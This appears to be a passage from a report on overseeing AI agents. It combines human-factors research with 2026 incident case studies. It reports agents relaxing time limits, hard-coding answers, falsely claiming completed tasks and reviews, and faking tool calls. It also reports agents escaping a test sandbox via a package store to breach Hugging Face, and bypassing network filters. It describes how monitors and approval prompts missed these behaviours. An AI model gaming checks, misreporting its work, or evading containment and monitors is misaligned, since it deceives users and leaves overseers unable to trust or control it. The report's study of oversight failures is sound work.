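A tighter tolerance would not have reliably fixed the problem, because the fly could have been even closer to the average. With other flies, the same shortcut might give a badly wrong answer. Even in this case, it discarded the variation between flies, which a biologist would need to judge whether the light had any real effect.

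Agents can also relax a constraint. In 2024, when Sakana AI was testing its research agent, The AI Scientist, some experiments ran past their time limit. Passi and Singh recount that the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Anyone who saw only the finished experiment would have assumed it had met the original limit.

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents break rules on the way to a result that is accepted as correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for an airline and an online shop. The benchmark's ordinary score depends mainly on the outcome, such as whether the database ends up in the right state. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the type of job, involved at least one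 violation, such as breaking company policy, misstating it to the customer or inventing a price. On the retail jobs, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher ordinary score than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% against 61%. When runs with violations were disqualified, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 27%.

A single false statement to a customer disqualified a run even if every action was proper, so many of these violations were not workarounds. In the airline runs, misstatements of policy made up 48% of Kimi's errors and breaches of policy 30%. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, which could have biased the comparison. However, Cao and colleagues checked all 131 suspect airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94%.

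*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a still higher rate on the benchmark's successor, tau2-bench, where an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke procedure at least once in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect score. Many of these breaches were formal, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and would not have worried a customer.

More serious cases include cheating. Secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute uses "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives hard-coded answers to programming tasks as an example, and warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

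### False reports of success

Agents also report finishing tasks that they haven't finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark whose database shows whether an action, such as a refund, really went through. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36%) the closing message told the customer that the job was done. These false reports occurred in only about 6% of all runs, but a customer whose job had failed would often not have known.

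False success accounted for 45% of failures on airline jobs and 47% on retail jobs, but only 3% on telecoms jobs, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. This suggests that independent checks discourage false reports or expose them before the conversation ends. But telecoms was the only domain with such checks, and Advani acknowledges that isolating the cause would require more domains like it.

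*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with their logs. The researchers gave 12 models sets of files to review, for example to audit the security of a billing service. Each model could handle all the files at once, and the prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

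By that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened or unseen in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. The agent claimed to have read everything in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in only 152. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones in the same family.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects for the agents to find. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. The rates are probably higher than in most agent work. The study used only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

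Evidence from real work is less alarming but incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from the SWE-chat collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something the agent had done. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although pushback became less frequent overall. The growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions, so it may partly reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which had a higher share of misreporting throughout. The study could count only the false reports that a developer caught and objected to, so it misses the cases in which the agent hid a fault completely.

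Researchers have not settled why agents make these reports. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that navigate an environment and interact with objects, and some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or reporting success may be their default way to end a task, but the test could not distinguish between these explanations. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, also made the opposite error. It reached its goal in 399 episodes but carried on without reporting it in 201 of them. Its reports seem to have been only loosely connected to the state of the task.

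Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to finish tasks. As a task gets harder, doing it takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little, and a grader who sees only a convincing final message may reward both equally. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In the file-review tests, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. The training may have helped with impossible tasks without carrying over to long and tedious ones.

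### What self-reports are still worth

Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks. Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6, as Smyth and colleagues note.

A model's written reasoning, the text it generates while working on a task, can omit what drove its answer, as several earlier studies found. Passi and Singh consider this text poor evidence for an audit, because it is long and can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Longer reasoning did not prevent false reports in Advani's data. The worst model on tau2-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, falsely reported success in 79% of its failures, and its reasoning tended to justify calling a task complete without verifying that it was.

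A model's account of its reasoning can reveal a fault even when the account is imperfect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a 2026 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers cases in which models obtain a good score without doing the task as intended. It cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of such episodes included an explicit rationale in the reasoning. Someone who read the reasoning would have had a clue in those episodes, but might still have missed it because the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The figure also leaves out any episodes that nobody detected.

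It makes sense to take an agent's reports of trouble seriously but give little weight to its silence. In the file-review study, 32% of all reviews were complete. If none of those complete reviews mentioned a gap, then 988 runs ended without an admission, and 366 of them, or 37%, were complete. The percentage would be lower if some complete reviews did mention a gap. Learning that the agent had admitted no gap would therefore give a user hardly any more reason to believe that the review was complete. An admission was far more useful, because agents that admitted a gap missed 77% of the planted defects, and their users at least knew that they had to look further.

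A report's wording can also contain evidence that a reader overlooks. Advani asked five language models to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and none scored above 0.65. The score is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but training it required the database's record of which runs had truly succeeded.

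These comparisons mostly assume that the log is accurate. It is usually more reliable than the agent's report, but it can also be wrong. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, according to METR findings that Smyth and colleagues cite. For the payment agent, the bank's statement would be stronger evidence than the agent's summary or a log that the agent can edit.

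### Faults between agents

Some faults do not appear in any single agent's output. Suppose the company splits the payment job between two agents. The first reads each invoice and passes on the supplier's name and the amount. The second looks up the account for that name and pays. The invoices include a company registration number that would distinguish the two Northgates, but the first agent isn't instructed to pass it on, so the second never receives it. A manager who checks each agent's output against its instructions will find nothing wrong with either.

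The biology laboratory had a similar problem when an agent moved data between programming languages. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent doesn't allow for the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, even though each program is correct by its own convention. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label is attached to the wrong moment in the fly's movement. Passi and Singh describe comparable breakdowns between agents, in which one fails to ask another for information it needs or passes on an incomplete account.

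Delegation can also make a false report harder to trace. In a second experiment, with 1,200 runs and six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helpers to which a main agent hands part of the work. Subagents made complete reviews more common. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher than when the main agent worked alone.

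One possible reason is that the main agent repeats whatever its subagents tell it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it compared the final report with everything that any of the agents had read. That comparison can't show whether a subagent exaggerated its own reading or the main agent exaggerated a subagent's accurate account.

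To find out which, someone would have to read the messages between the agents. Even a small job can produce a lot of them. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, in which researchers asked the system which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log was 7,230 words long.

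## Human attention to a system that usually works

Someone who reads every word of a long log may still miss the line that matters. A person who is shown a symptom has to notice it and then understand it in time. Human-factors researchers have studied these two steps for more than 70 years, mostly in aviation and industrial control. They distinguish four mechanisms that are all called inattention in everyday language.

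Vigilance declines when a person watches for a rare event for a long time. A clerk who has been checking account numbers for an hour notices less than at the start, even if the clerk distrusts the agent. Complacency means checking a system less because it seems reliable. A complacent clerk may be alert but busy with other work because the agent's payments have been right for two years. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, and it can decline when someone or something else does the work. The clerk might see Northgate's new account number without knowing that the agent merged two records on Tuesday. Skills fade without use. After three years without matching an invoice by hand, the clerk may not know how to tell the two Northgates apart.

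Vigilance and complacency mainly affect whether the clerk notices the changed number, while situation awareness and skill mainly affect whether the clerk can make sense of it. A rest break could therefore help a clerk whose vigilance has declined, but not one who has forgotten how the supplier records work.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that these problems follow from the way designers divide work between people and machines. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument goes roughly like this:

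1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator typically has to monitor the automation and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process. Both deteriorate without practice. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback.
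3. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for it.
4. People usually take over because something is wrong, so they need to take unusual actions. They ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment, but they are out of practice and have to work harder to correct their own clumsy control.
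5. Monitoring is no easier. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.
6. The designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

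Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most successful systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge reports no new experiment, and the support for the premises is uneven. A long line of vigilance research supports premise 5. For premise 2, Bainbridge cites studies showing that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. These studies show that skilled operators control the process better, but not how quickly they lose their skill.

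Premise 6 applies to some AI agents much better than to others. A clerk can check an account number against a letter from Northgate without knowing how the agent chose it. A biologist who receives an average speed for a group of fruit flies has no comparable document to check it against. Passi and Singh point out that people who use agents delegate discretion, the choice of what procedure to follow, as well as action. A supervisor may therefore have no agreed procedure to check the agent's steps against.

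People also sometimes distrust automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, which Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with a computer's help because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Vigilance

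Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from research Mackworth published in 1950. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. Researchers have since observed a similar decline in attention among people monitoring for cyber intrusions, operating semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

An observer watching a dashboard for a rare sign of trouble is doing much the same job as a participant in the clock test. An approver's job is less similar, because the screen keeps changing and every request needs a response. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the half-hour figure to both.

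Having to respond doesn't guarantee attention, though. Plants traditionally make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observes that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people miss more failures when automation behaves consistently. Forty people flew a simple PC flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems.

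*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same team on 24 adults, describes the design in detail. Sixteen malfunctions appeared on four gauges in every ten-minute block, and participants had up to ten seconds to catch each one the automation missed. The automation corrected 14 of the 16 in every block for some participants and nine for others, and for a third group it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. All participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but the researchers had also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

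In the first block, detection rates did not differ significantly between people with constant automation and people with variable automation. In all 11 later blocks, the variable group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation had missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The groups reacted equally fast. They also did equally well on the manual tasks, so the variable group did not gain its extra detections by neglecting the flying.

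More surprisingly, the constant automation's reliability made no significant difference. People monitored about as poorly when it caught nine malfunctions every ten minutes and left seven to them as when it caught 14 and left two. The researchers had predicted that consistency would affect monitoring, on the theory that people form an early view of a device and stop questioning it if it keeps behaving the same way. Passi and Singh write that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people get complacent. The simulator results support the slightly different claim that consistent performance was enough to produce complacency, even when that performance was mediocre.

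Poor human monitoring does less damage when the automation is good. If the automation catches a share r of malfunctions and the person catches a share h of the rest, together they catch

r + (1 − r) × h

The variable automation caught 72% on average, so a person who caught 80% of the remainder would bring the total to 94%. With automation that always caught 87.5%, a person would have to catch only 55% of the remainder to reach the same total. But if the automation stops altogether, the total falls to the share the person catches alone. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group's monitoring improved but never reached the variable group's level.

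In the 1993 paper, people who had no other task detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to have come from how people divided their attention, not from an inability to watch the gauges. The effect appeared when people had other tasks to do, and many people use an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime.

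### Situation awareness and the lumberjack effect

Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared several levels of automation on a single task to study how people take over when the automation fails. With more automation, people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse after the failure. Intermediate levels seemed the best compromise because they kept the person involved.

Later studies did not all agree. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the meta-analysis, later restated its result. The "lumberjack effect" means that more automation helps while it works but makes things worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder.

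The meta-analysis used Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how well two rankings agree. Take every pair of conditions in an experiment and check whether the more automated one also ranked higher on the outcome. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
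|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation clearly improved routine performance, but its drawbacks were less consistent. Five of the 11 experiments found that situation awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. The rankings recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

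The meta-analysis identified a boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses what to do. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six measured this outcome, and both came from a research group that also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible, because choosing an action probably helps people remember the situation, but two experiments are little support for a design rule. The meta-analysis also found no safe middle level of the kind Endsley and Kiris had suggested, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

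The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about silent faults than its headline result suggests. When the automation "broke down" in these experiments, it stopped completely and people had to do the job by hand. The −0.34 therefore describes how well people took over, not whether they would have noticed an agent quietly paying the wrong firm. The evidence about noticing is mixed into the measure of situation awareness, which included cases in which people followed incorrect advice or failed to act because the automation had not alerted them.

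### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator. The crews worked either manually or with a computerised system that helped them through the procedures at one of three degrees of automation.

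The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. The predicted decline in their performance during a failure did not appear, and neither did the expected effect on workload.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The failure was in a plant valve that would not close, not in the procedure system, and crews with more automated support might well cope better with that kind of failure. The measure of situation awareness covered which readings were important, not what they currently were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the benefit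 side of the trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. The small number of crews could explain why no harm showed up in the failure task, but it doesn't easily explain a rise in situation awareness. That result depends on whether the measure of situation awareness is valid.

The objection about the valve is the most relevant to AI agents. An agent that helps a programmer find a bug in someone else's code is in the same position as the procedure system, and more automation could easily help there. But if the agent wrote the bug, the agent is what has failed, and the nuclear study gives little reason to think the programmer would notice.

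There is good reason to doubt that students at a simple simulator can stand in for professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and consider it an open question whether the effect extends to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning go further. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should derive principles from observing complex work rather than try to deduce performance there from laboratory data. By the same reasoning, findings from a nuclear control room might not transfer to a programmer with a coding agent.

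It's hard to say what made the difference, because the nuclear study changed so much at once. Its participants were experts who worked in crews, where one person can catch what another misses, and they had realistic procedures and faced a different kind of failure. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise, the number of tasks or the quality of the display altered the trade-off, but only three of its experiments used experts, so it could easily have missed an effect of expertise.

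The effects of automation seem to remain unclear even when people do a familiar, real task such as driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more when the automation was on. Some reported suboptimal levels of mental workload, while others reported levels similar to those of manual driving.

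### Approval fatigue

The permission prompt is the nearest thing to these experiments in everyday agent use. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts around the time auto mode launched, according to Anthropic data cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's figure from August 2026 was 97%. Anthropic attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber concludes that per-action approval has become a formality.

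The approval rate by itself can't support that conclusion. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones for reasons such as preferring another approach. A user who caught every dangerous request would approve 96.90% of all requests, and one who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 96.99%. These rates are too close to tell the two users apart. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that the agent had started making better requests.

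The 13.6% is the real refusal rate from Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command. That test is much better evidence of inattention than any approval rate, but it is not yet evidence of fatigue, which implies that people paid attention at first and then stopped. To test for fatigue, an experimenter could show the dangerous command to some people after five harmless prompts and to others after 50. If refusals were less common after 50, fatigue would be a good explanation. If they were equally rare in both groups, people may not have understood the command, or may never have thought that checking it was their job.

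Anthropic's automatic classifier did much better on the planted commands, but it has the problem in Bainbridge's fifth premise. Resilient Cyber reports that when auto mode launched, the classifier missed 17% of a set of real actions in which Claude had gone further than it should. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warned that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who turn it on see far fewer prompts, and presumably get less practice at judging the actions the classifier lets through.

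### Which findings carry over to agents

Two of the agent experiments already described, *Looks Fine to Me* and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, are closer to ordinary work than tests that use a planted command. Both confirm that people overlook faults in an agent's work even when the evidence is available to them. The second also gives some reason to doubt that a clearer display is enough to prevent this.

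Neither result identifies the mechanism. Someone who never runs the test that would expose a defect may be complacent, or may not know which test to run. To show complacency in the 1993 sense, a study would need two groups that face identical agent errors, one after working with an agent that performed steadily and the other after working with an agent whose performance varied. Giving some participants no other task would also help, since that removed the effect in the flight simulator. Until then, applying the complacency findings to people who supervise agents is an analogy, though a fairly close one, because in both cases people check a machine's work while doing other things.

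The analogy is looser for situation awareness. A pilot or plant operator has to track a process that keeps moving. A programmer can usually stop the agent and read the code for as long as necessary, so a poor grasp of the current state slows the work but need not cause an accident. This advantage disappears when the agent is sending payments or changing a live database. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. They may be keeping track of the work by other means, as the nuclear crews perhaps did, or they may have become complacent about whatever they don't interrupt.

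Skill loss is the hardest of the four to study. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants did three tasks by hand, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. While a task was automated, they noticed between 25% and 50% of the small deviations planted in it, depending on the task. When they returned to manual control, their performance showed no lasting decline. This result is only mildly encouraging, because ten minutes is far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

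Bainbridge worried about a much slower process. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, which relied on skills that the next generation would never acquire. Many people who now review agents' code learned to program without agents and may be in the same position. Testing this would mean following the same programmers for years, and the agents they supervise would change several times during that period.

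## How long faults went unnoticed in practice

In an experiment on attention, the researcher knows when each fault begins, but at work people often work this out only afterwards, from logs, emails and the accounts of those who suffered the damage. They can use these records to measure the discovery delay, which is the time from when a fault starts to have effects to when the operator learns of them.

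The delay has two parts, divided by the moment when the first symptom became available, whether or not anyone looked at it:

discovery delay = (first symptom − start of effects) + (operator knows − first symptom)

Suppose the payment agent merges the two Northgates on 3 March and pays the wrong one on 6 March, and the company finds out from a letter of complaint on 27 March. The overwritten account number was in the log three days before any money moved, so the first part is −3 days. The second part, from the log entry to the letter, is 24 days, so the discovery delay is 21 days. A negative first part means the operator had a chance to prevent the harm. If the second part is long, better recording would probably not have helped, because the evidence was already there.

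Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose automated trading system went wrong in 2012. The other cases in the table involve AI models in 2026.

| Case | Effects began | Operator knew | Discovery delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's order router | 1 August 2012, 9:30 a.m. | At about the same time, but not the cause | Close to zero |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
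| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 44 to 74 days |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | At most 120 days |
| OpenAI's stopped training run | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | At most 5 days |

### Knight Capital

The fullest account of the Knight case is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

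Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left its code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the count that the function used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The defect had no effect for the next seven years. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg.

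The first symptom appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. The first part of the delay, measured from the market open, was therefore about −89 minutes. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived.

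Before the market opened, Knight had also received 212 customer orders meant for the day's first trades. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders for each one, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes, this produced four million trades and left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Senior staff at Knight noticed almost at once that positions were piling up in one account when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic warning and didn't display the account's $2 million limit, so a viewer had to know the limit to see that Knight had passed it. When trading was heavy, the screen also lagged and showed inaccurate figures.

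Staff noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, but the harm continued for three-quarters of an hour because the router kept trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. The loss came from the positions Knight had built up, and some minutes must have added more to them than others.

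The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole event if its monitoring had included the emails, which is easier to say in hindsight. The emails named a function that had been out of use for nine years, and a reader would have needed to know what it was and why it mattered that morning. Whether anyone would have noticed also depends on how many other automated emails the same people were getting, which the order does not record. Still, 97 messages about an unused function on the day of a new launch were a better clue than most operators get.

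### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype could exploit software flaws. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to each other, but many found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. From there they reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

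*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates when someone saw a sign of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What there was to see | Who saw it | What followed |
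|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | An internal OpenAI team | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network | A monitoring tool, then responders | Responders traced the activity to the test and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package store out of action, with signs that an intruder had taken administrator control | A monitoring alert, then responders | OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the hole and resumed testing on 7 July |
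| By 16 July | An intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's automated detection, then its staff | Hugging Face expelled the intruder and published a disclosure |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool, then responders | Responders began stopping the tests the same day |
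| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's responders | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

The nine-day delay runs from 11 July, when Hugging Face's internal data first leaked, to 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. The count could reasonably start earlier. It would be 12 days from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, 55 days from 26 May, when they first used the package store to reach outside sites, and 91 days from 20 April, the date of the earliest file that OpenAI has confirmed an agent wrote to the store. OpenAI has found no evidence that some of the 26 May activity, which was in an unrelated research workload, was connected with the July attack. The two longer figures therefore measure how long a pattern of behaviour went uncorrected, while the two shorter ones measure how long the attack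 went unrecognised.

The end point is just as debatable, because people in an organisation learn of a fault at different times. One team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance. If the delay ends when the first employee sees a symptom, the delay for the unauthorised internet access was nearly zero, which makes OpenAI look better. It makes more sense to measure the delay until someone who can halt the system understands that it needs halting.

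Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The dates suggest that failing to act was the larger problem. All three sightings before the attack reached a person, and on 27 June the responders worked out which test was responsible. In July they repaired the store but let the same kind of agent back into it two days later. They seem to have blamed only the software the agents had broken into, although the agents' readiness to break in was also a fault.

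Hugging Face had a shorter delay. The first leak came early on Saturday 11 July, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so staff probably began to respond on Monday 13 July or later. An AI-based system that sorted the company's security signals had flagged the attack, but according to the security company Anzenna, it did not raise the alert's priority, and the alert never reached the staff on call. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes Hugging Face's later estimate that the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes "any day of the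 week".

By the time the attack ended, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and read parts of some private datasets, according to OpenAI.

The weekend delay at Hugging Face mostly harmed Hugging Face itself. The attack was already over by OpenAI's extra week of delay, but that delay caused two other problems. First, Hugging Face had to investigate an attacker it could not identify, so it brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Second, the keys and code that the July agents had left in OpenAI's package store stayed there, and on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator control. Agents also read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from one of OpenAI's own systems that day.

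OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which checks the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI built and evaluated this monitoring after it knew what to look for. A page also may not be enough, since responders investigated the June alert and let the run continue.

Outsiders have not confirmed who saw what inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read transcripts and messages, but OpenAI's investigation was outside their scope, and they did not see its report before publication. Hugging Face's account independently supports the dates of the attack. OpenAI is the only source for the sightings in May, June and early July, although it had little reason to invent warnings it had failed to heed.

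### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

The Medicare case went unnoticed for longer. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August, 44 to 74 days later depending on the exact date. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

Discovery delay is defined as ending when the operator finds out, so it excludes the time the operator then took to notify the portal's owner. The full 84 days from access to notice mattered to the owner, because until it was notified it had no particular reason to check its records for the date of the access or change anything the agent might have seen. Whether an operator has a deadline for giving notice is a legal question, but slow notice has the same practical effect as slow discovery.

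Anthropic also disclosed the damage its own models had done. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported the company's statement on 30 July that three models had broken into real organisations during tests Anthropic had misconfigured. The earliest incident was in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

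The 120 days in the table run from April 1 to Anthropic's disclosure. They are an upper limit, because Anthropic could have known about some of the breaches well before it announced them. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's public admission about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. If so, the discovery depended on another company's accident, and the delay could easily have been longer.

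This kind of fault is hard to spot in a test where the operator has asked the model to attack something, because an attack in the log looks like expected behavior. The target reveals the fault, but only to someone who knows which addresses belong to the test and which belong to a real company. OpenAI's responders faced the same difficulty in June, when they traced the probing of their network to an evaluation whose purpose was to exploit software.

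### Faults that operators caught sooner

OpenAI noticed a fault in a September training run much sooner. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and pauses on other work followed. OpenAI had reported the event by 25 September, so it went unnoticed for at most five days and possibly much less.

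The fault was revealed by a connection to an outside service from a run that should not have had one. Network equipment can record such a connection regardless of what the agent reports about its work. An internal team had seen much the same symptom in May, when agents had internet access that the rules did not allow, but the work had continued. By September, OpenAI responded differently because, after the Hugging Face incident, it could no longer treat an agent's unauthorised internet access as a curiosity.

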